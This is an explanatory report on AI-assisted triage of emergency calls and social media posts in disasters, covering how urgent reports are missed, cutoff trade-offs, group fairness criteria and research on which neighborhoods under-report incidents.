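# AI triage of public reports in emergencies: who is missed and who bears the cost

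## What does it mean to triage public reports, and what is a miss?

Triage means sorting reports by urgency to decide which get a response first, which get one later and which get none. In this report, a dispatcher is the person who takes an emergency call or decides what to send. Dispatchers put a cardiac arrest ahead of a broken wrist, usually with the help of a fixed list of questions. In recent years, software has taken over parts of this work, such as transcribing speech, translating it, scoring messages for urgency and, on some lines, answering the phone.

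Sorting matters most when there are more reports than people can handle. Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, while two dispatchers were on duty in the city of Kerrville. CBS News reported that they answered 435 emergency calls, 106 of them between 5 and 6 a.m. In that hour, each dispatcher had an average of about 68 seconds per call. Once they had the basic facts and could do no more by phone, they had to hang up and take the next call. The Texas Tribune (2025) described recordings of the calls, including ones from a firefighter clinging to a tree and a family breaking out through their roof. A fair test of AI triage compares it with how dispatchers actually work, including on nights like this.

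### One flood report, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a woman is upstairs in a flooded house with her father, who depends on an oxygen machine. The power is out, the water has reached the fourth stair, and she speaks Spanish.

A person in an emergency first has to report it. Their phone may have no charge, or they may doubt that anyone will come. Emergencies in some groups are reported less often than those in others (the reporting gap), and software used later in the process cannot recover the missing reports.

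Someone then has to receive the report. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the sheriff of Harris County, which includes most of Houston, said that 911 dispatchers had missed some calls "due to volume" and were trying to call back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Houston, pleas for help go out over social media* (2017). In Kerr County, some calls went to neighboring centers under high-volume rules, according to ABC13's *Texas flooding 911 calls from hard-hit Kerr County released*. This keeps the line open, but the dispatcher who answers may not know the roads.

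Suppose she gives up on the phone and posts a plea online instead. People in Houston did this during Hurricane Harvey when they could not get through to 911, and the Coast Guard's social media team handled rescue requests, according to AFCEA's *Social Media Proves a Lifeline for Harvey Victims*. But *UPDATE 5*, a Coast Guard bulletin from the same storm, asked people not to report distress that way. The Coast Guard told TIME that it watched social media, but not in a way suited to emergency response. A clear post might therefore not reach anyone whose job was to act on it.

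If her call does connect, software may transcribe and translate it. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes tools that recognize the caller's language and translate speech and texts into English in real time. She mentions the oxygen machine in a few hurried words over the noise of water. If the software drops those words, every later step works from a report of two healthy adults on a dry upper floor, and a dispatcher who knows no Spanish can't check the translation against what she said.

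Next, software sorts the report into categories. MIT Urban Risk Lab's *REACT AI*, for example, is a research project that classifies flood images and text for city emergency centers in Japan. Its image models predict whether a picture shows a flood, whether it is informative, how severe the damage is and what kind of humanitarian problem it shows. The lab plans a dashboard where staff could correct the labels, and the team could then retrain the models on the corrections. The lab concedes that damage severity is partly a matter of opinion. The models could easily rate the damage as minor in a photograph of brown water on a staircase with no person in the frame.

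A report also needs a location, because a boat crew cannot act on even an urgent report without knowing where to go. Location extraction, working out from a message where help is needed, is a particular problem on social media. In *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who work in or alongside emergency management, and five of them raised it as a critical problem. One, at a county agency, described asking people who had posted without a location where they were. Some of them did not want to tell the government.

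The system then ranks her report against all the others. It may also merge similar reports, which removes duplicates when two neighbors call about the same house but loses a household when they are calling about different ones. Next, a person reviews the list, normally from the top. The reviewer can correct the software's mistakes, but only in reports they reach and have time to question. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which is called automation bias. Finally, a dispatcher sends a unit if one is still available.

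Small losses at each step add up. In a made-up example, if each of the seven steps after the report (receiving, transcribing, classifying, locating, ranking, reviewing, sending) kept 95% of the urgent cases that reached it, and the failures were independent, about 70% would make it through all seven. A vendor's figure for one step, even a good one, doesn't measure losses in the other six.

### Channels, and how much the software decides

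The woman's chances depend a good deal on the channel she picks. A 911 call normally connects her to a live dispatcher. Text-to-911, where the local center supports it, sends written messages to the same place and suits people who cannot hear or cannot safely speak. Centers also run non-emergency or "administrative" lines, which are ordinary phone numbers for matters such as noise complaints. Social media posts are public but not addressed to anyone in particular. In wars and large disasters, aid organizations run hotlines by phone or messaging app, and the same hotline can receive questions about food distribution and reports of people under rubble.

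How much the software decides also varies. Some software only transcribes or summarizes calls. Nashville's center has used live speech-to-text on calls since June 2024, according to CISA, and the dispatcher still hears the caller. The software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, goes further. When it detects certain keywords, it alerts a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live. Seattle and New Orleans have also used AI for 911 calls.

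Automatic answering is a bigger change, because for a while no human is on the line. CISA's example is Jefferson County, Colorado, where an AI assistant handles up to 40% of administrative-line calls. Charleston County, South Carolina, uses an AI call taker on its administrative lines and has an online portal. A regional center in Massachusetts planned a phased start on non-emergency calls, with multilingual support, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). All three keep the AI off the emergency line. That is sensible, but it relies on callers to recognize an emergency. A man with chest pain who doesn't want to bother anyone may well call the non-emergency number.

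The form of triage with the least human involvement is automatic discard, where software drops a report and no person ever sees it. None of CISA's examples treats 911 calls this way, but social media filters routinely discard posts so that nobody has to read them. When software only transcribes a call or prompts the dispatcher, an urgent report is usually lost only if both the software and the dispatcher fail, whereas automatic discard can lose one through a software failure alone.

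### Counting misses

A miss, or false negative, is a report of real, urgent need that the system discards, ranks too low or sends to a slower service. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report that the system flags as urgent when it is not. Suppose a city receives 1,000 reports in a flood, of which 100 are truly urgent, and the software flags 150 for a person to read:

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
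|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly urgent reports that the system flags. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, or one minus recall. If the system flags 80 out of 100 truly urgent reports, recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

Most such systems score each report, and somebody chooses the cutoff above which a report goes to a person. With a lower cutoff, the system might flag 300 reports instead of 150 and catch 95 of the 100 emergencies. Misses would fall from 20 to 5, but false alarms would rise from 70 to 205. Local emergency managers told the MIT Urban Risk Lab's team that it takes about 10 minutes on average to assess a report and start a response. At that pace, 150 flagged reports take 25 hours of staff time, 300 take 50, and reading all 1,000 would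 take 167. Catching 15 more emergencies for 25 more hours of work seems worthwhile, unless the hours have to come from the same two people who are answering the phones. No formula can choose the cutoff for the agency, because the choice depends on whose time to use and whose risk to accept.

The table fits a yes-or-no filter best, but many misses are less clear-cut. When floods hit Hat Yai in southern Thailand in November 2025, the authorities had more than 40,000 requests for help. The Star's *Hat Yai flood crisis escalates as 3,000 red-zone cases need urgent evacuation* (2025) puts the most urgent group at 3,000 cases. A family can come to harm even if nobody discards its request, because being placed outside the red zone leaves it behind those 3,000 cases. For a ranked list, recall therefore has to include a time limit, for example as the share of urgent reports that reached a person within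 ten minutes.

An automatic call taker can also cause delay if it spends two minutes on questions before passing the caller on. Diversion means that a center transfers callers it judges less urgent to a telephone nurse line instead of sending an ambulance at once. This may be the better service for most of those callers, but it is a miss for the one having a stroke, even if a competent person answers.

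A missed report leaves much less evidence than a false alarm. When a crew drives out and finds nothing, they complain, and there is a record of the time and cost. But nobody opened the discarded post, and the log may list the diverted call as successfully handled. The caller may try again and get through, which hides the first failure. Or a relative may learn days later what happened, with no way of knowing that software was involved. Staff feel each false alarm but rarely hear about misses, so their complaints all push agencies to raise the cutoff.

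### Why agencies want it anyway

Surges like the one in Kerr County are the most dramatic reason for triage. They also bring repeat calls, because people who cannot get through hang up and dial again. In 2017, Houston officials begged callers to stay on the line. Relatives and bystanders add more calls. AFCEA reported that citizens who had seen pleas online began phoning the Coast Guard's national command center about them. Purohit and colleagues interviewed someone at an emergency response center that works across a continent, who recalled 20,000 comments during wildfires in Turkey. Some asked for help and others gave thanks for help already sent, so a person or a system has to separate the two.

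The everyday reason for triage is staffing. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that many centers are short of people and take a lot of calls that are not emergencies. Calls that go unanswered also count as misses. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* cites a survey of 1,975 public safety workers, nearly 60% of whom reported staff shortages. A year earlier, burnout had overtaken shortages as the top worry in the survey covered by NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). NENA, the 911 professionals' association, ran that survey with Carbyne, a company that sells call-handling systems. Vendors were involved in both surveys and gain when agencies feel overstretched, but the complaint is too widespread to dismiss as a sales pitch.

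### How common it is in late 2026

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, a report for the trade site EMS1, wrote that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch published *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026), apparently about the same survey, which it attributed to APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications, and RapidSOS, a technology vendor. The gap between 42% and two-thirds is probably due to what counts as "exploring".

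The survey supports the claim that it is now normal for a 911 center to have AI or be considering it, but neither number is the share of centers where AI handles calls today. The 42% includes centers that are only evaluating a product, and transcription counts as AI use although it isn't triage. Respondents were individuals, so any share of centers depends on how the surveyors handled multiple responses from the same center. People with an interest in AI may also have been readier to reply. Rules are still being developed, and APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a working group that is writing a best-practice standard.

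Agencies mostly use social media to talk to the public and to get a general picture of events, which emergency managers call situational awareness, although Purohit and colleagues point to hundreds of papers on software that filters, ranks or summarizes crisis posts for human operators. The team analyzed 153 survey responses, mainly from the United States and Portugal. Over 75% of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly, but only 24% listed monitoring during incidents as a purpose, and under 20% listed continuous monitoring. The most critical barrier was a lack of staff or management support for 36% and unverified information for 29%. The respondents were volunteers, and their answers date from 2022, before chatbots made text easier to sort, so the figures may well have changed.

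Research has focused on filtering public posts, although AI is in daily use on emergency calls. Academics can test filters on public posts much more easily than they can get recordings of calls.

In one exception, during the Hat Yai flood, volunteers and developers collected posts, used AI to sort 20,000 messages by risk group, patients and map coordinates, and passed them on to get help to the victims, according to Thairath Online's *‘Teng’ Reveals Using System to Sweep Flood Data from Social Media* (2025). The leader of a political party announced this on Facebook.

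## How can an accurate system miss one group far more often than another?

Recall is an average over everyone who sends a report, so a small group can fare much worse than the overall figure suggests. The numbers in this example are invented. During a flood, a city receives 10,000 reports. Group A sends 9,000 and group B, whose members speak a different language, sends 1,000. Software scores each report, and staff have time to read the 870 that score above a single cutoff.

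| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Urgent reports | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged reports | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Urgent and flagged | 405 | 30 | 435 |
| Misses | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% | 13% |

A vendor could honestly advertise the overall recall of 87%. But B's miss rate is four times A's, and B has 31% of the misses with only 10% of the urgent reports. B has so few urgent reports that they barely affect overall recall. If the software had missed all 50 of B's urgent reports, overall recall would still have been 81%.

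Accuracy, the share of all reports that the software sorts correctly, is an even worse guide. It is 95% for both A and B: counting misses and false alarms, the software makes 450 errors on A's 9,000 reports and 50 on B's 1,000. Software that flagged nothing would also be 95% accurate, because 95% of reports aren't urgent. Since half of the flagged reports are urgent in each group, the staff who read them wouldn't notice a problem.

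### When is a report worth reading?

Suppose reading a report takes c minutes of staff time, and the agency would give M minutes to avoid missing an urgent one. If a report has probability p of being urgent, leaving it unread is as bad, on average, as losing p × M minutes. Reading it is worthwhile when p × M is greater than c, or when p is greater than c/M. If c is 1 and M is 1,000, the cutoff is 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

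This applies the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the same kind of ratio for detaining defendants before trial. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the cutoff for detention is a 50% chance that the defendant will commit a crime.

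The simple version assumes that staff recognize every urgent report they read. If they recognize only 80% of them, the cutoff rises to 0.125%. M is harder to set. A value of 1,000 minutes is under 17 hours, which seems low for a life, yet even then the cutoff is so low that the city should read nearly every report, which would take about 167 hours. The city can't do that during a flood, so the cutoff depends on how many people are free to read.

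This rule does not depend on group. As long as a miss does equal harm in both groups, a 3% chance of an emergency deserves the same attention whoever sent the report. Suppose the city used calibrated scores with a cutoff of 5% for A and 2% for B. Staff would read B reports with a 3% chance of being urgent while A reports with a 4% chance sat unread. Reading 100 of those A reports instead of 100 of those B reports would find one more emergency, on average, for the same work. Such swaps are possible until the two cutoffs are equal, so a single cutoff minimizes the total cost. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* for decisions that use the true probabilities, and showed that it also holds when the number of people selected is fixed.

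### Two ways to get the same gap

B's 40% miss rate may arise because its urgent reports are harder to distinguish from its other reports, perhaps because poor translation removed important details. Suppose the software gives a score of 50% to the 810 flagged reports from A and the 60 from B, and half in each group turn out to be urgent. It gives A's other 8,190 reports a score of 0.55% and B's other 940 a score of 2.1%, and these scores also match the proportions that are urgent. The software is then perfectly calibrated in both groups, but any cutoff between 2.1% and 50% produces the table above.

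A group's error rates depend on how its members' risks are distributed above and below the cutoff, so two groups can have different error rates under the same cutoff. Economists call this statistical problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. A single cutoff gave the two populations different false positive rates.

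A calibrated system can also badly neglect a group. In another of their examples, a malicious official wants to release every white defendant. He ignores what he knows about them individually and gives them all the group's average risk of 20%, which is below his cutoff of 30% and still counts as calibrated. Similarly, triage software that can't read B's language at all might give every B report a score of 5%, the share of B reports that are emergencies. With a cutoff of 10%, it would miss every emergency in B and still be calibrated and 95% accurate for that group.

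The other possible cause is miscalibration, meaning that the software scores B's reports too low. Suppose 6 of the 165 lowest-scoring A reports on the reading list are urgent (3.6%), compared with 15 of the 165 B reports just below the cutoff (9.1%). Staff would then find 9 more urgent reports by reading those B reports instead of the A reports. The same cutoff applies to both groups, but B's reports have to be more likely to be urgent than A's to reach it.

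Scores can become skewed like this when the software lacks relevant information about a group, so hiding group membership from it can make its scores less fair. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) built models to predict diabetes from the records of 477,558 people in the UK. The model without ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian and Black patients, and it benefited Asian patients less than a model that included ethnicity. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In one Florida county, women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five.

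Poor information and skewed scores can produce the same table of miss rates, so an agency can't identify which problem it has from those rates alone. A better test is to compare how often reports close to the cutoff turn out to be urgent in each group, which requires reading some of the reports that the software discarded.

### Moving the cutoff when staff time is fixed

Suppose the scores are skewed and the city lowers B's cutoff. Staff read 165 more B reports and find 15 more emergencies and 150 more false alarms. To make time, they skip the 165 lowest-scoring A reports they would have read and miss 6 emergencies, for a net gain of 9 emergencies found.

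If the scores are calibrated, the same policy would cause many more emergencies to be missed. To equalize the miss rates, staff would have to replace about 196 of A's reports, each with a 50% chance of being urgent, with B reports that each have a 2.1% chance. They would catch about 98 fewer emergencies in A and about 4 more in B.

| | A's misses | B's misses | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 45 (10%) | 20 (40%) | 65 |
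| Skewed scores, lower cutoff for B | 51 (11%) | 5 (10%) | 56 |
| Calibrated scores, equal miss rates | 143 (32%) | 16 (32%) | 159 |

The gain of 9 is itself a sign of bad scores. With accurate probabilities, a single cutoff would already have found as many emergencies as possible, and moving it could not have helped. The city could also fix the problem by recalibrating the scores separately for each group and keeping one cutoff, and staff could end up with exactly the same reading list. People who object to separate cutoffs but accept separate calibration are, in this case, objecting to the description. (The law may still care about the description, which is a matter for the rules on treating groups differently.)

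### Fewest misses, equal misses or the worst off first

An agency that wants the fewest total misses should accept the swap when the scores are skewed and refuse it when they are calibrated. Refusing it would leave B's miss rate at 40% while the software and staffing stay the same.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a fairness test called equal opportunity, which requires the software to miss truly urgent reports at the same rate in both groups. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false alarm rates. An agency can meet equal opportunity without retraining the software by setting a separate score cutoff for each group.

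Their best argument is that equal opportunity gives the decision maker a reason to improve the software. Under a single cutoff, the software's errors burden the group it classifies poorly, while equal opportunity shifts that burden to the decision maker. I expect this to work when the agency responds by adding staff. Reading 165 more B reports without dropping any of A's would take 165 minutes, or 11 minutes per emergency found. But when staff time is fixed, the burden falls on people in A, and the agency may have no incentive to improve the software.

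Another aim is to give priority to the worst-off group, even if total misses rise. Pursuing this aim fully leads back to equal miss rates. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) proved in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that minimizing harm to the worst-off group with fixed resources results in equal harm across groups. As long as one group has a higher miss rate, the agency can lower that rate by taking reading time from the other group.

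*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) links the two aims in a similar way for groups with equal base rates, meaning the same share of truly urgent reports. It also shows that when information about one group is worse, equal opportunity can send most of the resources to that group, and that the loss in correct decisions has no upper limit. In the calibrated version of the invented city, staff would read 26% of B's reports and 7% of A's, and would miss far more urgent reports overall.

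They suggest a compromise called proportional fairness, which roughly means comparing the percentage changes in emergencies found, weighted by each group's size. For two groups of equal size, it guarantees at least half as many correct finds as the best possible allocation, apart from any calibration error. That guarantee is weak, but the criterion gives sensible results in the invented city. With skewed scores, A's finds fall by 1.5% and B's rise by 50%, so the swap is worthwhile even though A has nine times the weight. With calibrated scores, A's finds would fall by 24% and B's would rise by only 14%, so the city should keep the single cutoff.

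A system can also give some priority to the worst off with little loss of overall benefit. In a second model, for lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped scans at 3% of people and varied the cutoff for the most deprived fifth. One unit of benefit was the difference between one person having the disease and not having it. Across the best available combinations of cutoffs, overall benefit varied by 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2.

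### What the impossibility results rule out

Two well-known proofs are often summarized as "fairness is impossible", but both have conditions.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements. In terms of triage, they are:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the expected share of urgent reports among those with a given score equals that score.
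- Balance for the positive class: urgent reports have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: reports that are not urgent have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that scores can meet all three only if the information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. They also proved that scores can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

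Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined yes-or-no decisions. Let p be a group's base rate, precision the share of its flagged reports that are urgent, and the false alarm rate the share of its non-urgent reports that are flagged. Then, for each group:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision is the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the groups cannot have both equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates. The only exception is when there are no false alarms.

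Neither result explains the gap in the invented city, because 5% of reports are urgent in both groups. The city can meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' requirements, although the sure way to do so is to give every report a score of 5%, which is useless for sorting. The gap comes from poor information or skewed scores, and the city can address either.

Precision can also differ between groups. It is equal in the invented city because every flagged report has a 50% chance of being urgent. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that even perfectly calibrated scores generally give groups different precision once a cutoff turns the scores into decisions.

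Chouldechova's conflict does arise if B's base rate is 10% instead of 5%. With 50% precision and a 10% miss rate in both groups, the false alarm rate would be 4.7% for A and 10% for B. That difference could lead a court to wrongly detain more people in B. In triage, a false alarm mostly takes up staff time, so an agency can usually tolerate unequal false alarm rates to equalize miss rates. The impossibility results are therefore less of an obstacle in triage than in criminal justice.

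### Should each group have its own cutoff?

The best evidence in favor comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020). They tested models for choosing people for mental health outreach in Kansas, apartment buildings for safety inspections in San Jose, students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school projects at risk of going unfunded on a donation site. Before correction, recall differed widely between groups, by 50% in the Kansas case and by as much as 250% in El Salvador. To equalize recall, the team used past data to set a separate cutoff for each group, then tested the cutoffs on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. Because each program could help only a fixed number, this means the programs reached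 about as many people in need as before.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues analyzed data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, keeping the share detained at 30%. Equalizing false positive rates between black and white defendants increased violent crime by those released by an estimated 7%, and equalizing detention rates increased it by 9%. These increases are serious, but neither constraint equalized miss rates, so the results do not directly contradict those of Rodolfa and colleagues.

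The total loss depends on how many decisions change and how much is lost with each change. Goethals and colleagues found that it tends to be small when an agency selects almost nobody or almost everybody, and highest when it selects about as many as the model would pick without a limit. It is also small if one group is tiny, because there are few decisions to change. A flood filter that passes on roughly as many reports as there are emergencies could be close to the point where the loss is highest. Rodolfa and colleagues found negligible losses in the four programs they studied, but none of those programs handled emergencies, so I wouldn't assume the result carries over.

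The main argument against separate cutoffs is that they treat people with the same risk differently. If scores are calibrated and misses are equally harmful, a lower cutoff for B means that some reports from A go unread while reports from people in B who are less likely to be in danger are read. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can harm the group it is meant to protect, and that estimating risk well and treating similar risks alike is often better.

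But they allow for exceptions, including unequal costs and limited resources, both common in emergencies. If people in B have no second phone to try and no neighbor who can call for them, a miss may harm them more. If a miss in B counts as 2,000 minutes instead of 1,000, the cost rule itself halves B's cutoff, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The agency needs evidence about what happens after a miss, since it could otherwise justify any cutoff by choosing a convenient cost.

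On balance, separate cutoffs work well for skewed scores if recalibration isn't practical, and reasonably well where misses are more harmful in one group. They work poorly for missing information when staff time is fixed. A better translation or a reader who knows the language would help B without taking anything from A. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives some theoretical support for this approach. It proves that, for well-behaved data, greater accuracy within a group reduces infra-marginality there, within a margin.

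### Emergencies that nobody reports

These criteria apply only to reports the city received. Suppose A had 500 emergencies and B had 100, so 90% of A's emergencies led to a report but only half of B's did. If each urgent report is about a different emergency and help reaches every flagged emergency in time, end-to-end recall is 81% for A (405/500) and 30% for B (30/100).

More generally, the end-to-end recall of a group is a product:

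P(reported) × P(readable, if reported) × P(flagged, if readable) × P(located, if flagged) × P(acted on in time, if located)

Each probability applies only to that group's emergencies that got through all the earlier steps, so the steps don't have to be independent. In the example, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 for B. The second number in each product combines reading and flagging, and the remaining steps always succeed.

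In the skewed-scores case, lowering B's cutoff would raise its end-to-end recall from 30% to 45%, while A's would fall from 81% to 80%. The two groups' miss rates among reports would then be almost equal, but a person in B would still be far less likely to get help, and even perfect software couldn't raise B's recall above 50%.

Past decisions can determine who appears in the data. A bank, for example, knows who repaid only among the people it gave loans to. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved that in such cases, a correction that equalizes error rates in the data can leave the same groups at a disadvantage in the whole population.

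This also limits what a fairness audit of disaster software can find. In *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest* (2023), Mihunov, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict where people in the Houston area requested rescue online during Hurricane Harvey. They checked it for bias using nine measures of social vulnerability and digital access, and found no obvious problem except a minor one related to housing and transportation. But they had no record of who needed rescue, so they compared the predictions with the requests people made. If the residents of a flooded block sent no requests, a prediction of zero for that block counted as correct.

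## Which people's emergencies never enter the system?

A neighborhood that sends no flood reports may be dry, or it may have flooded while its residents couldn't report it or didn't try. Researchers can't tell which from reports alone, so they have to estimate the true number of emergencies from other data, and their conclusions about the reporting gap depend on how accurate that estimate is.

The best evidence comes from 311, the service that residents of New York and many other North American cities use to report problems such as potholes, fallen trees and flooded streets. Cities publish their 311 records, so researchers can compare them with other signs of what happened. However, 311 is not an emergency line, and people may well be quicker to report a threat to someone's life than a blocked drain.

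### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

One method relies on several people reporting the same problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, applied it to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. It has four steps:

1. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is down, but not how long it has been there.
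2. From then on, the researchers count further reports of the same tree by other people, until the city inspects or fixes it or 100 days pass.
3. They divide the number of further reports by the number of days. The result is the rate at which people in that area report a problem that definitely exists.
4. One divided by that rate is the average delay between a tree falling and the first report.

The count has to start after the first report because every tree in the records has at least one. Including it would make people in areas with few reports seem more likely to report than they are.

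Suppose the reported trees in each of two areas wait a total of 200 days for the city. In that time, people send 40 further reports in the first area and 10 in the second, or 0.2 and 0.05 a day. The average delay before someone reports a hazard is then 5 days in the first area and 20 in the second. Under the same model, the chance that nobody reports a hazard while it lasts is e^(−rate × days). For hazards that last ten days, that is 14% in the first area and 61% in the second. If the city receives reports of 100 such hazards in each area, the true totals are about 116 and 254.

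In the real data, the estimated reporting delay for a dangerous tree in poor condition averaged 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. A one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate, and the same increase in income with a rate about 5% higher. The model behind these figures assumes the same ratio between boroughs for every kind of problem, so it can't show whether the gap narrows as danger rises. In a second version without that assumption, the median time from incident to repair for the highest-risk trees, including the wait for a first report, was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens.

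The method needs independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues think it could work for 911 calls about incidents that several people see, which would include a highway crash. It can't work for the woman upstairs in a flooded house with her father, because no passers-by are there to report the emergency too.

Another method uses flooding in neighboring areas to infer where floods went unreported. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) applies it to 311 reports of street flooding in 2,221 New York census tracts after Hurricane Ida in 2021. The model treats each tract as either flooded or dry, though nobody can observe which. A tract is more likely to be flooded if the tracts next to it are. The probability of at least one report from a flooded tract depends on who lives there, and dry tracts produce no reports. The model is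 used to generate thousands of possible flood maps consistent with these assumptions and the actual reports, and then to count how often each tract is flooded.

Let q be the chance that a tract flooded, judging by its neighbors, and r the chance that its residents would report a flood. If no report arrives:

chance of a flood = q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q)

Suppose q, the chance of a flood before considering reports, is 60%. If residents report 80% of floods, their silence lowers the chance to 23%. If they report only 20%, the chance is still 55%, and the city should probably send someone to look.

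The model estimates reporting rates by finding which kinds of census tract send no reports when neighboring tracts do. Across three storms, it estimated that white residents' average reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents', 18% higher than Hispanic residents' and 12% higher than Asian residents'. But it doesn't account for drainage or local rainfall. If tracts with mostly Black residents sent no reports because they had better drainage, the estimates could wrongly show under-reporting there.

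Nobody had a record of which tracts flooded, so the team tested the model on later reports. Using reports from roughly the first four hours, the model ranked a tract with later reports above one without them 68% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for two simpler methods. A version that assumes everyone reports at the same rate also scored 68%. The test therefore supports the idea that floods cluster, but gives little support to the racial differences in reporting.

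Two other studies used evidence that doesn't depend on residents' reports. One, *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 926,212 dashcam pictures from a storm that hit New York on 29 September 2023. An AI model identified pictures of flooded streets, people checked a sample, and a spatial model estimated the flood risk in each tract. About 1 million people lived in high-risk tracts, and 433,079 of them (43%) lived in tracts where nobody reported flooding to 311. At equal estimated risk, reports were more likely to come from tracts with higher incomes, more white or Asian residents, or fewer Hispanic residents. Most of the cameras belonged to ride-share drivers, so the pictures show streets and not basements. The 43% also counts everyone in a tract with no reports, and most of them may have had nothing to report.

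Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, compared 9.6 million reports to 311 with 1.04 million city inspections from 2021 to 2023. They excluded inspections prompted by complaints, because these would have reproduced the gaps in the complaints. The correlation with inspectors' ratings was 5.3 times as high for predictions based on both sources as for predictions based on reports alone. The inspections covered matters such as street surfaces, parks and rats, but not floods.

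The four studies agree on income and race, but not on much else:

| Effect on reporting | Liu and colleagues | Agostini and colleagues | Balachandar and colleagues | Franchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for true incidents | Repeat reports | Neighboring reports | Inspections | Dashcam pictures |
| Higher income | More | More | More | More |
| More white residents | More | More | More | More |
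| More Hispanic residents | More | Less | – | Less |
| Older residents | Less | Unclear | More | – |

The agreement is reassuring because each substitute has different flaws. However, Garg worked on all four studies, which all rely mainly on data from New York. Some demographic patterns were different when Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis in Chicago. The evidence on age is conflicting.

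### Who appears on social media

Fewer than 1% of tweets include coordinates, so Fan, Esparza and colleagues, in *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data*, counted tweets that named a place. They studied 84 Houston neighborhoods during Hurricane Harvey and 57 North Carolina cities during Hurricane Florence in 2018, and used claims for federal disaster aid as a proxy for damage.

Most tweets were about populous areas, but larger places got slightly fewer tweets per resident. The number of tweets scaled with population to the power of 0.86 in Houston and 0.93 in North Carolina. In Houston, a place with twice the population got about 1.8 times as many tweets, or 9% fewer per person. A small town is therefore at a disadvantage mainly when responders or software look for places with many posts.

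The team found no significant link between attention and income, education, unemployment, language or minority share, but this is limited evidence that attention was equal. In Houston, median income averaged $63,459 in the areas with the most attention and $52,255 in the others. With only 84 areas, a real difference of that size could easily fail a significance test. The team had also removed areas with too few geotagged tweets, which probably had some of the fewest tweets overall. Aid claims are also a form of report, because somebody has to know about the program and apply.

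Xiao, Huang and Wu (2015), cited by Fan and colleagues, studied tweets from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. They found that socioeconomic factors, including wealth, were an important predictor of how many geotagged tweets came from a census tract. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016), who also studied Sandy, found a link between the number of tweets and distance from the storm's path. Tweets seem to reflect both how badly a storm hit a place and who lives there.

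*Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found white users overrepresented and Black and Hispanic users underrepresented in disaster discussions on Twitter, by amounts that varied between regions.

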